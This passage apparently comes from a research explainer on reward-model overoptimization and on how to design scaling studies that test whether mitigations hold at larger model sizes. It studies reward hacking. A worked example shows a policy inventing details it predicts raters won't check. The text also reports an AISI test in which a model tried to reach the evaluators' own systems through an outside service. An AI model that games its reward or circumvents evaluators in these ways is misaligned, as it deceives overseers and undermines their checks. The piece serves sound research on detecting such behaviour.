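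Reward-model size changed the ranking of methods here too. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the models from successive rounds was not significantly better than using the latest one. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging them or taking their lowest score came close to the best version by the fourth round. Wolf and colleagues tested only one policy size, partly because Gao and colleagues had compared two policies and found that policy size didn't change the shape of the curve.

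### Curves that agree and then part

To extrapolate beyond the tested model sizes, researchers must choose a curve, and their results may not show which one is right. Suppose they measure how many percentage points a mitigation adds to the win rate at four policy sizes, from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The invented example below compares two curves. Each time the policy doubles in size, the benefit falls by two percentage points on one curve and by a fifth of its value on the other.

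| Policy size | Benefit falling by two points per doubling | Benefit falling by a fifth per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 billion | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| 4 billion | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| 8 billion | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 64 billion | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| 256 billion | −4.0 | 2.0 |

The two curves differ by at most 0.4 points up to 8 billion parameters, and detecting a difference that small would take more than 100,000 comparisons at a single model size. At 256 billion parameters, one curve predicts that the mitigation does harm, while the other predicts that it still helps.

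Two formulas can also agree over one range of optimization pressure and differ widely beyond it. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning formula, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, fitted their win rates about as well as a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n. For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the reinforcement-learning formula stays within about 0.1 of a quadratic that starts at zero and has the same peak, for KL divergences between 25 and 100 nats. At 225 nats, the reinforcement-learning formula gives a gold score of 0.88 and the quadratic gives −0.09. At 400 nats, they give 0.02 and −2.83.

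The choice of curve may matter less for the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues could barely distinguish log M from √(log M) for their smallest proxy. If the two curves match at both ends of the tested range, 600 and 300,000 comparisons, their predicted gains differ by only about 10% after a hundredfold increase beyond it. A researcher can therefore extrapolate further in data than in optimization pressure, if nothing else changes.

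### Strategies that no small model tried

Anyone who fits a smooth curve across model sizes assumes that larger policies do the same things as smaller ones, only to a greater or lesser degree. Gao and colleagues cite a counterexample from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested agents in a varied set of reinforcement-learning environments, and in some of them the agents' behaviour shifted suddenly as they became more capable, a change known as a phase transition.

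A gradual increase in skill can produce such a shift. Suppose that raters check 40% of the factual claims in an answer, and that the reward model has learned their reactions. It gives 1 point for an invented detail that raters would not check and subtracts 3 for one that they would. A policy that can't tell these cases apart loses an average of 0.6 points per invented detail, so training removes the habit. If a policy can predict what raters will check, however, it can limit its inventions to details it expects them to skip.

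| Accuracy in predicting checks | Average reward for an invented detail |
|---|---|
| 60% | −0.23 |
| 65% | −0.06 |
| 70% | +0.11 |
| 80% | +0.43 |

Policies with an accuracy below two-thirds would learn to stop inventing details, but policies slightly above it would learn to invent them routinely. A curve fitted only to the less accurate policies would predict almost no inventions at any size, and a mitigation tested only on those policies would not have been tested against this behaviour.

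Gao and colleagues explicitly exclude policies that manipulate the reward model, and they suggest that such manipulation might cause phase changes that break their trends. In the AISI tests, a configuration error made one task impossible, and the model used a strategy that evaluators might not plan for: it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. AISI warns that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect, even if they don't cheat more often.

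### A workable scaling study

Testing whether a mitigation's benefit persists as models grow requires at least four policy sizes, but not the largest models available. The policies should preferably come from one model family so that they share most of their training. With the Qwen3 family, which Raychev and colleagues used, a researcher could fit curves at 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and test them at 32 billion.

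Fitting the curve to only three sizes leaves very little information about its accuracy. If the measured benefits scatter around a straight line by about one point, the 95% range for the next size in an evenly spaced series is about ±23 points with three fitted sizes, ±7 with four and ±5 with five. Repeated runs at each size narrow the range by giving a separate estimate of the scatter, but they can't show that the line is the right curve.

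The study could proceed as follows:

1. **Train two reward models.** They should differ in size, for example 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but learn from the same human comparisons. Every policy trains against both. If the benefit changes with the reward model at a fixed policy size, the researcher will know that policy size isn't the cause.
2. **Run both arms at the smaller sizes.** Four policy sizes, two reward models, two arms and three seeds make 48 runs. Repeating one combination with a quarter of the comparisons takes six more and shows whether the amount of data matters.
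3. **Continue past the control arm's peak.** The researcher should find the peak separately for each size. A fixed limit of 460 steps was ample for the 8-billion-parameter policy that peaked at step 130, but too short to show how the two smallest policies would decline.
4. **Fit several curves.** She fits the mitigation's benefit at equal pressure, and the KL divergence at which quality peaks, against policy size. The candidates should include no change, a steady change per doubling and a change that levels off.
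5. **Record a prediction.** Before the largest run, she writes down each curve's forecast, its margin of error and the result that would refute it.
6. **Run the largest size.** With both reward models, both arms and three seeds, this takes 12 runs. She uses the same rules for tuning and stopping as before, and reports the result even if every curve fails.

When Gao and colleagues successfully predicted results in advance, they extended only the optimization pressure. Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula using policy size, judge size and judge type to 16 combinations of these variables, and it accounted for 95% of the variation in gold ratings. They present the formula as a description of their results and did not use it to predict outcomes at a new model size.

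The largest run should be at a model size where the competing curves differ clearly. In the invented example, the two curves differ by 0.9 points at 16 billion parameters, 1.9 at 32 billion and 3.1 at 64 billion. Telling them apart would take about 23,000, 5,300 and 2,000 human comparisons respectively, even without variation between training runs. Each comparison costs money, so the saving from collecting fewer may cover part of the cost of a larger final model.

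The researcher should also read the largest policy's answers, especially those the reward model scores highest, and look for behaviour that was absent at smaller sizes. Even an accurate forecast could be a coincidence, with a new exploit offsetting an improvement elsewhere. If she finds a new strategy, the curve from the smaller policies describes a different process, and she needs to test more sizes above the one where the strategy appeared before extrapolating again.
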